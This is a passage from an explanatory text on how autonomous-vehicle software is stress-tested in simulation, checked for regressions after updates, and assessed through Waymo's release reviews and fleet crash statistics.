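To repair the software, engineers need examples of crashes, preferably plausible ones, and may not need a crash rate. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a program, called the solver, that controls the car's surroundings at each time step, for example by moving a pedestrian. The driving software responds, and the simulator reports how likely the solver's action was and whether the car has crashed. The solver learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a method known as *reinforcement learning*.

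The reward directs the solver toward likely failures. It penalizes unlikely events and, as *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains, the distance by which a run misses a failure. A failure in which a pedestrian hesitates and then steps out therefore scores higher than one in which the pedestrian sprints at the car.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports using the method to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. The search found several categories of near-collision, which the researchers passed on to the developers. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to improve on, by searching for situations where ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. The results became part of the certification case that RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted. A car developer could similarly search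 for situations where a new release crashes and the old one doesn't.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, but it doesn't show how often the software fails, which depends on the combined probability of all possible failures. Suppose release A can fail in just one way, with a probability of one in a million, and release B can fail in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million. The search finds a more likely failure in A, but B fails 1,000 times as often. Counting the failures found doesn't show the failure rate either, because a search returns to areas where it has already found failures. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), 52% of the tests chosen by one search method ended in a confirmed failure. That is a good result for a search, but it doesn't estimate how often the software would crash on ordinary trips.

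A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that a solver rewarded for likely events may learn to produce only those and never reach a crash. Hints such as the distance to the pedestrian help, but someone has to devise them. Their Go-Explore method found failures without such hints at a pedestrian crossing where other reinforcement learning methods had found none.

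### Training traffic to be dangerous

Feng and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling. They trained the surrounding traffic, while the car under test kept its own software. At each step, a separate calculation picks the most dangerous nearby vehicle and a hostile manoeuvre for it, such as a sudden cut-in. A neural network sets the probability that the vehicle does this. Every other vehicle behaves as drivers do in recorded traffic, so most steps leave the run's importance weight unchanged.

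Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because nearly all of the training data came from moments when no crash was possible. Feng and colleagues' *dense* learning discards those moments and joins the remaining ones together. In a preliminary experiment, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

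They tested the trained traffic in simulation and with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. The car drove on two test tracks in Michigan while a computer added virtual vehicles around it. The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
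| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The motorway simulation provides the best evidence that the method works. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic and 3.15 million in the trained traffic, where the car crashed about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the crash rates agreed overall and for each type of crash.

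The larger speed-ups on the tracks are less certain. The comparison figure of 25 million runs was calculated rather than measured with a real car, and no independent measurement confirms the estimate from the 156 runs. So few runs could easily miss a kind of crash that the trained traffic rarely provokes. The speed-ups also compare only the number of runs and leave out the computing needed for training.

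Such an error arose in an earlier version of the training, in which the network collected its own training data. The simulated traffic caused more and more crashes, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate came out too low. Feng and colleagues corrected this by collecting the data with a fixed set of behaviours. They could see the error because they already had the correct rate from ordinary traffic. A developer who needs the method usually won't have that rate.

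The estimate also applies only to the traffic model and the conditions it includes. The study varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles but left out weather. Because the other vehicles on the track were virtual, the car's physical sensors never had to detect them.

Some developers now build simulators from *generative world models*, neural networks that learn from recorded drives to produce the next camera image or laser scan. An engineer can use such a model to generate a scene that no car has filmed, such as a fallen tree in a snowstorm. This lets a search cover many more situations, but it makes crash rates harder to estimate. Importance sampling needs the ratio of P(x) to q(x), and an engineer who requests a snowstorm doesn't usually know how much likelier the request made each detail of the scene. The model may also generate something impossible, such as a cyclist who vanishes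 behind a van, so someone has to check whether a simulated crash was the driving software's fault.

### The same test with different results

All these methods rely on the simulator to give the right verdict, so it should at least give the same verdict when engineers run the same test twice. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random tests ten times each in five combinations of simulator, driving software and test design. For the least stable requirement in each combination, between 1% and 74% of tests passed in some runs and failed in others. Both extremes came from the BeamNG simulator, with 1% for lane keeping on an empty road and 74% when the car had to keep its distance from other vehicles.

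Unstable tests can't all be dismissed as glitches. Two of the researchers watched recordings of 40 such tests. In 28, the runs differed in ways that could happen on a real road, such as the car hitting another vehicle in one run and missing it in the next. In 11 others, vehicles behaved erratically, for instance by spinning on the spot. Only one test showed physically impossible events, in which the streets disappeared from under the car.

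Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2026), in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated why the same simulated scenario can give different results when it is run again. They ran 220 benchmark scenarios ten times each in CARLA, and in 96 of them the number of collisions or other violations changed between runs. This happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, though they tested it with different software and scenarios. Almost all the CARLA scenarios began to diverge within the first three sets of sensor data, so the main cause is probably how the simulator sets up the scene. Small early differences can then grow. In one scenario where another car cut in, that car took a slightly different path each time, which led to a severe crash in one run and a milder one in another.

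If a test fails in 20% of runs, a single run will miss the failure 80% of the time, and two runs of unchanged software will disagree 32% of the time. Ten runs will reveal the failure 89% of the time. It therefore makes sense to record each test's failure rate instead of a single verdict. To save computing time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers that identify unstable tests fairly accurately after one run, so that engineers can repeat only those. The failure rate still applies only to the simulator, because the variation may come from details irrelevant to driving, such as the order in which a processor finishes its tasks.

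*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes failures repeatable. The tool records the messages between the parts of the driving software and replays them to the part that plans the car's path. It reproduced all 658 collisions from a set of full simulations, with the same result every time. Replaying a failure helps to find the fault, but it can't fully test the repair. If the repaired software brakes earlier, the car will be somewhere else a second later, and the recorded messages will no longer match what its sensors would detect.

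Unstable results also occur in systems other than cars. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies this problem in systems including a small wheeled robot.

### Moving a suite to another simulator

A test suite that stays in use longer than its first simulator has to work in the next one. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, Ali tried this with 32,580 simulated roads from SensoDat, a public set of lane-keeping tests for the BeamNG simulator. Ali wrote a program called OpenCat to convert the roads for the simpler Udacity simulator and found that their shapes matched the originals almost perfectly. However, 98% of the tests passed in Udacity, compared with 61% in BeamNG.

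The simulator alone can't explain this difference, because the driving software changed too. BeamNG's built-in driver has access to the whole course of the road, while the Udacity tests used DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. Udacity also has simpler physics, which makes the car easier to control, and the two sets of tests may have used different limits for leaving the lane. To separate these effects, a tester would have to run the same driving software in both simulators with the same pass criterion. Whatever the cause, the old pass and fail labels were of little use in the new setting, where a team that had kept only the 12,654 failed roads as its hard tests would have found most of them easy.

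Sorokin and colleagues came closer to isolating the simulator's effect on test results. They ran the same driving software through 592 scenarios in both a low-fidelity simulator and a high-fidelity one. The low-fidelity simulators gave the software the exact positions of other road users and simplified the scene or the car's movements. The two simulators produced the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, and most of these matching results were passes. When the results differed, the failure usually occurred in the high-fidelity simulator.

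The cut-in tests give the most extreme example. In 3,675 tests, searches that used only the less detailed simulator found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, whereas searches in the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 tests.

SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues' method, learns to predict where a faster simulator will agree with a detailed one, and uses the faster one only there. In the same amount of time, it found about twice as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. It is good for finding failures but less suitable for approving a release, because when the researchers reran a sample of the faster simulator's passes in the detailed one, 16% to 20% turned out to be failures.

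*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) looks for failures that occur in two simulators, which are less likely to result from an error in one simulator. Requiring agreement removes false alarms, but it can also remove a real failure that only one simulator is detailed enough to show. A cautious team would use agreement to decide which failures to investigate first, and wouldn't count a test as passed when the simulators disagree.

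### Comparing simulation with the track

Even the detailed simulator only approximates reality, so engineers run the same scenarios on a track and compare the results. A high overall rate of agreement can hide missed failures. Suppose the car fails 8 of 100 scenarios on the track, and the simulator reproduces only 2 of those failures and shows no others. The results agree in 94% of scenarios, but the simulator misses three-quarters of the failures. Engineers should therefore report missed failures separately, and the paired tests should include plenty of scenarios close to the boundary between passing and failing.

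Staging such scenarios is dangerous, so Feng and colleagues surrounded a real car with virtual traffic. Military testers had already done something similar. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that feeds simulated objects to the sensors of a real uncrewed vehicle. A separate onboard program, the Watchdog, takes corrective action if the vehicle breaks a safety limit, for example by entering a forbidden area. After the test, engineers adjust the original simulation to match the test conditions and compare its results with what the vehicle did. Checking whether the vehicle passed in both was straightforward, but Scheidt and colleagues were still working on how to explain the vehicle's behavior.

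These mixed tests check the vehicle's real brakes, steering and computers. They can't validate the sensor model, because that model generates the sensor data about the virtual objects. To validate it, engineers need to compare its simulated readings with real sensor readings of real objects, such as a mannequin in the rain.

### Validating a simulator, and doing it again

Coley, Fulker and McConachie (2019), in *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing*, recommend two steps for accrediting a simulator. The developers should build it with the procedures used for other safety-critical software, then show a statistically significant correlation between its output and real-world observations. They also suggest starting with components. A laboratory would test a detailed sensor model against the real sensor, then use a simplified version in simulations of the whole vehicle. They consider sensors,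 the physical environment and human behaviour the hardest things to model.

Correlation alone is too weak a test of a simulator. If a car stops in 20, 30 and 40 metres on the track and in 17, 27 and 37 metres in the simulator, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated stop is three metres too short. Software that would stop the car a metre too late to avoid a pedestrian would pass in the simulator. Engineers also need to limit the size of the error, and should set the limit well below the margin by which the software passes its tests. The comparison validates the simulator only for the conditions compared, so stops on dry asphalt don't validate it for ice.

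The part of the simulator that decides whether a run passed needs testing too. Osikowicz and colleagues mention a known collision-detection fault in the version of CARLA they used, which may explain some of the unstable results. Engineers can check this part of the simulator by running scenarios with a known outcome, such as a car driving straight into a wall.

Several kinds of change can make an earlier validation out of date:

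| What changes | What may go wrong | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator version or computer | Different physics or timing changes the results | Known scenarios, several runs each |
| Road layout | The map still shows an old lane or speed limit | Map against a new survey |
| Camera or laser scanner | The model reproduces the old sensor's errors | Real and simulated readings of the same objects |
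| Tyres, brakes or weight | The simulated car stops too soon | Stopping and steering on the track |
| Operating area | Traffic behaves differently, so the weights P(x)/q(x) are wrong | Traffic model against local recordings |

Osikowicz and colleagues warn that simulators can behave differently on faster or slower computers if they schedule events by wall-clock time.

New driving software can also undermine the validation of an unchanged simulator. Suppose the simulator draws shadows too softly. An old release that detected other cars mainly by laser may have been unaffected, while a new one that relies more on cameras may do better in simulation than on the road. It therefore makes sense to repeat some track tests with each major release, as Waymo does with its 70 or so scenarios.

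If a repeated comparison shows that the simulator has become less accurate, engineers have to correct it and rerun the tests that depended on the faulty part. They also have to decide what condition the simulated vehicle should be in. Most simulations model a car in good condition, but the fleet will include cars with worn brakes and scratched camera covers. Engineers could measure this wear on the oldest vehicles and enter the values in the simulator to check whether the current release still passes.

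## Regression experiments after software updates

Once engineers trust a simulator, the most direct way to check an update is to run every test on both the old and new releases and compare the results. This takes a lot of computing time, especially if the update goes to several vehicle models or if unstable tests need many runs each. Developers therefore often run only part of the suite, or start with the tests most likely to fail. They then have to decide whether a few changed results mean the update made the system worse.

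### Running fewer tests

*Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025) reviews 122 studies of ways to save testing time. (ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a popular framework that connects a robot's programs through messages.) *Minimisation* permanently removes tests that seem to duplicate others. *Selection* picks the tests that an update could affect. *Prioritisation* keeps all the tests but runs the most promising first.

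Test suite minimisation, selection and prioritisation can each miss a regression. Suppose a delivery robot waits correctly for a car in daylight and at dusk, and the company minimises its suite by deleting the dusk test as a duplicate. If the next release handles dim images worse, no test will reveal it. Selection fails when engineers misjudge what a change affects. For example, they may skip the braking tests after updating the parcel hatch software, even though the new software uses so much processor time that the robot brakes late. Prioritisation skips tests only if a deadline cuts the run short, in which case the tests at the bottom of the list are not run.

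NASA's guidance *SWE-191* describes more and less cautious ways to select regression tests. A minimal set runs every changed statement at least once. A larger one includes every test that uses a changed component. "Safe" selection leaves out only tests that could not reveal a fault in the modified software, which engineers can guarantee only under well-defined conditions. NASA also wants teams to keep tests that found errors before, and to repeat all safety tests after even a minor change to safety-critical software or to anything running on the same computer. Most tests of a driverless car are safety tests, so a developer who followed this rule could leave out very few and would use these selection methods mainly to find failures sooner.

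### Ranking tests by how nearly they failed

A test that the old release only just passed seems a likely place for the new one to fail. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, built a method called CRISP on this idea. It works in three steps:

1. Engineers run every test on the old release and record the smallest margin by which it met the requirement. If a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the one ahead and the gap shrinks to 25 metres, the margin is 5.
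2. After an update, they run the tests in order of these old margins, smallest first.
3. If time is short, they compare the margins of different vehicle models in the same scenario. When the largest and smallest differ by no more than a chosen threshold, they run only the model with the smallest margin and let its result stand for the rest. Otherwise they run them all.

On a simulated stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway, for example, the margins of seven vehicles differed by only 0.94. With a threshold of 5, CRISP runs just the pickup truck.

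Bombarda and colleagues tried this on two driver-assistance functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, in seven simulated vehicles ranging from city cars to the pickup. Twelve of the 22 driving scenarios were copied from real roads. The old release passed all 224 resulting tests. They then made five updates, each weakening one function. The last two columns of the table show the results when CRISP ran just one vehicle per scenario.

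| Update | Tests that now fail | Tests run to find the first failure: CRISP | The same in random order | Failures missed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control may use only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 3 | 3.2 | 7 | 26% |
| Cruise control follows at 10 m instead of 20 m and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 9 | 2.8 | 1 | 26% |
| Lane keeping may use only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 1 | 4.8 | 6 | 30% |
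| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 1 | 2.6 | 17 | 30% |
| Lane keeping takes in only a tenth of the curve ahead | 7 of 91 | 1 | 13.2 | 0 | 30% |

Ranking the tests helped most in the last update, where failures were rarest. Across all five updates, the average failing test came about 26% of the way through CRISP's order and 51% of the way through a random one. An existing method, which ranks tests by sudden jumps in the system's output, placed the average failing test 31% of the way through but needed fewer tests on average to find the first failure (1.6, compared with 3.0 for CRISP).

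CRISP did worst at finding the first failure in the second update, which changed the cruise control's target following distance from 20 metres to 10. Margins from the old version were a poor guide to failures in the new one. Random ordering was also lucky to find a failure as early as it did. With 23 failures among 133 tests, it should need 5.6 tests on average to find one, and Bombarda and colleagues tried only five random orders. Before re-running any tests after such an update, engineers have to decide whether the 20-metre criterion still applies.

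Selection is riskier than ranking. On average, running one vehicle per scenario saved 3.3 hours and caught 79% of the failures, but on the fourth update it missed 17 of 25. Vehicles that had behaved alike under the old release no longer did, so the chosen vehicle's result was a poor guide to the others'. With a lower threshold, CRISP saved some time on the cruise-control updates without missing any failures, but Bombarda and colleagues found no such threshold for lane keeping. Engineers have to set the threshold before they know which kind of update they are testing.

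The count of failures found is also inflated, because it includes tests that nobody ran if the vehicle representing them failed. In the last update, all seven failures came from the same scenario, so a single run counted as finding all seven. One failure is enough to stop a release, but the team should run all seven vehicles after the repair.

The reported times are hard to reconcile. Bombarda and colleagues say the tests take about equally long, so running one vehicle in seven should save about 86% of the time, but they report savings of 26% to 30%. They also give 59 hours for the whole suite, though the times for its two parts add up to about 24. The failure counts are therefore more useful than the hours.

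The updates also broke an unusually large share of the relevant tests, between 8% and 36%. A real update that has passed its developers' own checks may break one test in a thousand, and the experiment doesn't show that CRISP would find that test early. Both functions used conventional control software, with no retrained neural network.

### Predicting failures from the road

Other methods try to predict failures from features of the road. SDC-Prioritizer, which Birchler and colleagues introduced in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (2021), orders simulated drives by road features that engineers can calculate in advance. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best orders found so far, to put varied, quick tests first. The better version of SDC-Prioritizer took 25.5% less time than a random order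 to find dangerous scenarios, but only 3% less than a simple greedy method. In the first fifth of testing time, it found about 63 more faults than the greedy method.

In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) examined whether the car's behaviour provides information beyond the features of the road. They took 6,122 lane-keeping tests from SensoDat, the set of simulated roads that Ali moved between simulators. The car had left its lane in half of these tests. For each test, they calculated 19 features of the road and 181 of the drive, such as how much the steering varied.

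The next step was *instance space analysis*, which selects the features most closely related to the outcome and places every test on a two-dimensional map. Engineers can then see where failures cluster and which regions have few tests. The analysis kept five road features and five driving features. Failures typically occurred on roads with a long straight followed by a sharp bend, where the car had gathered speed and then had to steer abruptly.

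Finally, they trained classifiers on 80% of the tests and tried them on the rest. The table shows the results for the best one, a random forest.

| Features used | Share of failures it identified | Share of its predicted failures that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Road only | 87% | 91% |
| Driving only | 81% | 76% |
| Both | 92% | 96% |

Only the first row allows a team to predict results without running the tests, although Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present the whole approach this way. Driving features exist only during or after a run. A team could use features from the old release's run, much as CRISP uses old margins, but would then have to assume that the new release drives similarly. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that changing the control software, which is normal in regression testing, may make the predictions less accurate and require retraining.

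The figures also come from a set of tests in which half failed. Suppose instead that a new release fails 100 of the 10,000 tests in a mature suite. With the same error rates, the road-only classifier would flag about 930 tests, of which 87 would be real failures. Running those 930 first would be worthwhile, but skipping the other 9,070 would miss 13 failures, possibly including the most serious ones.

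### Retraining a learned component

For ordinary software, engineers can often choose tests by *change analysis*, which traces the parts of a program that a change could affect. Jiang and colleagues describe a tool that records which files each test uses. It skipped up to 75% of tests without missing a real fault.

Tracing a change to decide which tests to rerun doesn't work well when the changed part is a neural network that processes camera images. Retraining usually alters nearly all of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the network uses them for every image. The change therefore affects every test that involves the camera, and engineers can't leave any of those out. If their tool compares only program code, it may find no change at all, because the weights are in a separate file.

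A software update can also affect parts of the system that nobody changed. Suppose a retrained perception network outlines a parked van 20 centimetres wider than before. The unchanged planning software now classifies the remaining space as too narrow and stops the vehicle behind the van. Jiang and colleagues point out that conventional regression testing relies on changes having local effects, while in autonomous systems a small change can cascade through perception, planning and control. Timing changes can also alter behaviour, because programs may respond differently when they receive the same sensor data in a different order.

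A developer can instead run stored camera images through both the old and new networks, which takes much less computation than simulating whole drives, and then prioritise driving tests that contain the images on which the networks disagree. DeepGini, one of the methods in the review, starts with images on which the new network has low confidence, but it has trouble finding errors that the network makes with high confidence.

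### Negative flips

A retrained network can be better on average and still fail where its predecessor succeeded. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an image that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flips − negative flips (each as a share of all images)

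If an update raises a network's accuracy on 100,000 street images from 95% to 96%, the new network may have corrected 1,000 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 3,000 and made 2,000 new ones. Both appear in a report as a one-point gain. The 2,000 new errors might include failures to recognise hundreds of cyclists at dusk whom the old network had recognised. The rest of the software, and perhaps a human supervisor, may have relied on the network to recognise such cyclists.

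Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips with a training method called *focal distillation*. The new network learns from the correct answers and also learns to match the old network's output, with extra weight on images the old network got right. This preserves old successes while copying fewer old mistakes. They also found that negative flips fell further, with no loss of accuracy in the new model, when the old reference model was an *ensemble*, a group of networks whose outputs are combined.

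An update can make a network lose abilities besides accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, in which the updated network no longer resists deliberately altered inputs that the old one resisted. A developer who counts only errors on ordinary images would miss them. Researchers are still looking for better training methods, as in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

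For a driverless car, the number of flipped images is only a first warning. A car sees a pedestrian in dozens of successive images, so missing one may not matter, but a brief lapse at the wrong moment can cause a crash. Engineers therefore also have to compare the releases on complete driving tests.

### A paired comparison on 1,000 tests

Suppose the old release passes 990 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 985. Because both ran the same tests, engineers can compare them test by test.

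| | New release passes | New release fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 978 | 12 | 990 |
| Old release fails | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 985 | 15 | 1,000 |

The totals differ by only five, but 19 results changed. The other 981 can't show which release is better, because both did equally well on them. If the update made no difference overall, each changed result would be as likely to be a new pass as a new failure, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7, in either direction, is

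p = 2 × [C(19,0) + C(19,1) + … + C(19,7)] / 2¹⁹ = 2 × 94,184 / 524,288 ≈ 0.36

where C(19,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 19 tosses. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. A split this uneven would occur in 36% of comparisons between equally good releases, so the result is weak evidence that the new release is worse. For p to fall below the usual 0.05, the split would have to be at least 15 to 4.

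The comparison is also weak evidence that the update did no harm. An approximate 95% interval for the change in the pass rate runs from 1.4 percentage points worse to 0.4 points better, so the failure rate may have more than doubled from its original 1%. A small number of changed results cannot settle the matter, because even five new failures and no new passes would give a p-value of 0.06. If the comparison had found no new failures, the zero-failure formula would still allow new failures in up to 0.3% of similar situations.

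The p-value concerns the average over the whole suite, in which every test counts equally. If nine of the 12 new failures are late arrivals and three are collisions with pedestrians, the three collisions need investigation whatever the p-value, even though seven other tests newly pass. An engineer would replay each collision on both releases, find the first point where the two releases' outputs differ, and try nearby speeds and distances to see how far the failure extends. This investigation may show that the test itself is at fault.

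### Separating chance from regression

Some of the 19 changes may not be due to the update. In the CARLA experiments, the same software could pass a simulated test once and fail it the next time. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 tests fail in 20% of runs on either release. If engineers run each test once per release, these 40 will produce about six new failures and six new passes, even though the update did not affect them.

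To check whether the update caused the failures, engineers can run each of the 19 tests another 20 times on both releases. That takes 760 runs, fewer than a single pass through the suite. If the old release never fails a test and the new one always does, the update almost certainly caused a regression. If both releases fail it four times out of 20, the test is unstable and the first result was chance. Results in between are harder to interpret. One failure in 20 runs on the old release against six on the new one gives a p-value of 0.09. If the failure rates stay the same over 60 runs on each release, with three failures against 18, the p-value falls to about 0.0005.

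When engineers repeat tests whose results changed after an update, they should leave the original runs out of the failure count. They chose those tests because the results changed, so including the original runs makes the difference between releases look larger than it is. Repeating only the changed tests also misses some regressions. If an update raises a test's failure rate from zero to 20%, the new release still has an 80% chance of passing the first run, and engineers would then not repeat the test. The most safety-critical tests are therefore worth running several times on every release, whatever the first result.

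Today's best language and image models score much lower when they have to answer correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from questions it sometimes did, and a single run can't tell these apart.

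The results are also relevant to minimisation and to CRISP's use of one test to represent several. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. A team that had kept one variant from each family would have missed most of these failures. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused some model to fail, and they didn't test driving software, so the percentages don't apply to cars. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about deleting a perception test because a similar one passes.

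### How a suite loses value

A test suite that is useful for the first release can be of little use by the fiftieth, partly because developers choose software by its score on the suite. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate versions that would each pass 98.5% of situations of the kind in the suite. On 1,000 tests, each score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. If the versions fail independently, the best of the 20 will typically score about 99.2%. The team releases that version and reports a failure rate of 0.8%, although the true rate is 1.5%. In practice, the versions will share many failures, so choosing the best score will understate the failure rate by less.

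Developers also repair the failures they find. Correcting the cause of a misjudged cut-in will help the car handle similar cut-ins too, whereas adjusting a setting until the car passes at a gap of exactly 25 metres mostly improves the score. After several years of either kind of repair, the release passes nearly every test, and developers can no longer use the suite to tell a good update from a very good one.

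Test situations also become outdated. A suite built before rental scooters spread through a city contains too few of them, and camera recordings from an old vehicle don't show what a new sensor would capture. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of testing at several companies, recommends adding failures, human interventions and newly encountered situations from the road to the regression tests. This keeps the suite current but also makes it harder over time, so a falling pass rate may reflect the new tests rather than worse software.

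There are several remedies, each with a cost:

- *Hidden tests* stay with the evaluators, like the Department of Defense's separate test data. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private. Each reported score still reveals a little, and once developers see the details of a failure so that they can repair it, that test is no longer hidden.
- *Refreshed tests* replace old situations with recent ones. Kelly and colleagues call for continual renewal. To keep the results comparable, engineers have to run the previous release on the new tests too.
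- *New parameter values* keep the scenario but change details such as the gap and speed in a cut-in. As with the hospital's secret ward rounds, both releases have to face the same values.

Suppose the new release passes 99.5% of the familiar tests and 97% of tests with new values. Developers may have tuned the software to the old values, or the new values may be harder. If a reference driver model also does worse on the new values, they are probably harder.

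Image recognition offers some reassurance about reusing the same tests. Many people expected networks' scores to be badly inflated after almost a decade of comparisons on the same public test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this by collecting new images in the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, the best-known collection, and by 3 to 15 on a smaller one called CIFAR-10. But networks that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and their lead was larger. If the progress had come from tuning to the old images, the newer networks should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

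Driving suites are probably more vulnerable to overfitting than ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison used tens of thousands of images, and researchers mostly looked at the overall score, whereas a driving team may have a thousand scenarios and work on every failure until it is fixed. The image results suggest that an old suite can still rank two releases correctly even when its pass rate no longer accurately estimates performance in new situations. A company can check this by periodically comparing the rankings from old and hidden tests.

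### How Waymo approves a release

A regression result is only one part of the decision to release an update. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) requires the company to reassess its readiness for each software upgrade, major hardware change, significant expansion of the operating domain or move to driverless operation. If the company isn't ready, it must delay the step until engineers have dealt with the critical problems.

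*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses in this review. The review covers one combination of software, hardware, vehicle, use, places and number of cars. Nine of the criteria follow.

| Criterion | What the review examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above the risk target |
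| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the release passes the tests attached to each requirement, and the risk from any it doesn't pass |
| Collision avoidance testing | Whether it avoids conflicts started by others as well as a reference driver would |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
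| Impeded progress | How often it stops improperly, drives too slowly or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Its behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Whether the tests cover foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones still turn up |

To assess predicted collision risk, engineers estimate the crash rate from real and simulated collisions and near-collisions, explicitly compare it with the rate for previous releases, and relate any change to the engineering work behind it. The other criteria mostly compare the release with a target or a reference driver, so a release can meet them despite performing worse than an earlier one, as with the pedestrian crossings in Waymo's collision avoidance suite.

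The 12 new failures from the worked comparison could count in several parts of such a review. A collision with a pedestrian would count in both the collision tests and the assessment of vulnerable road users. If the car started stopping for parked vans, that would count under impeded progress, which prevents a developer from making the collision figures look better simply by making the car drive more cautiously. A failed requirement doesn't automatically block the release. Engineers assess the risk, and if it is more than "very low", they track it in a separate risk-management process.

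Waymo decides in an internal review whether to release an update, and no formula determines the outcome. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine all the risks of an autonomous driving system into one number, so reviewers weigh quantitative and qualitative results together. Because the paper gives no targets, an outsider can check whether Waymo considers the right kinds of evidence, but not how large a regression it would accept.

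Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed method for deciding whether to release an update. Companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* described combining requirements, measurements and engineering judgement instead of applying one universal threshold. The result can be a full release, a release in a smaller operating domain, more testing or a redesign. This flexibility is useful when a regression affects only one condition, such as heavy rain, because the company can keep the new software out of heavy rain until the regression is fixed. But it also lets a team under pressure explain away a bad result. One safeguard is to write down before the tests which new failures would stop the release.

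Even a careful review is a prediction about how the release will perform on the road. Favarò and colleagues treat that prediction as provisional until observations from the deployed cars confirm it for the same operating domain.

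## Crash records of deployed fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. That includes 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes on those miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts any crash in which a Waymo car in traffic touched something, whoever was at fault.

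The intervals in the table follow from the crash counts and treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | 93% (85–97%) |
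| Injury, cyclist involved | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Injury, motorcyclist involved | 8 | 43 | 82% (63–92%) |

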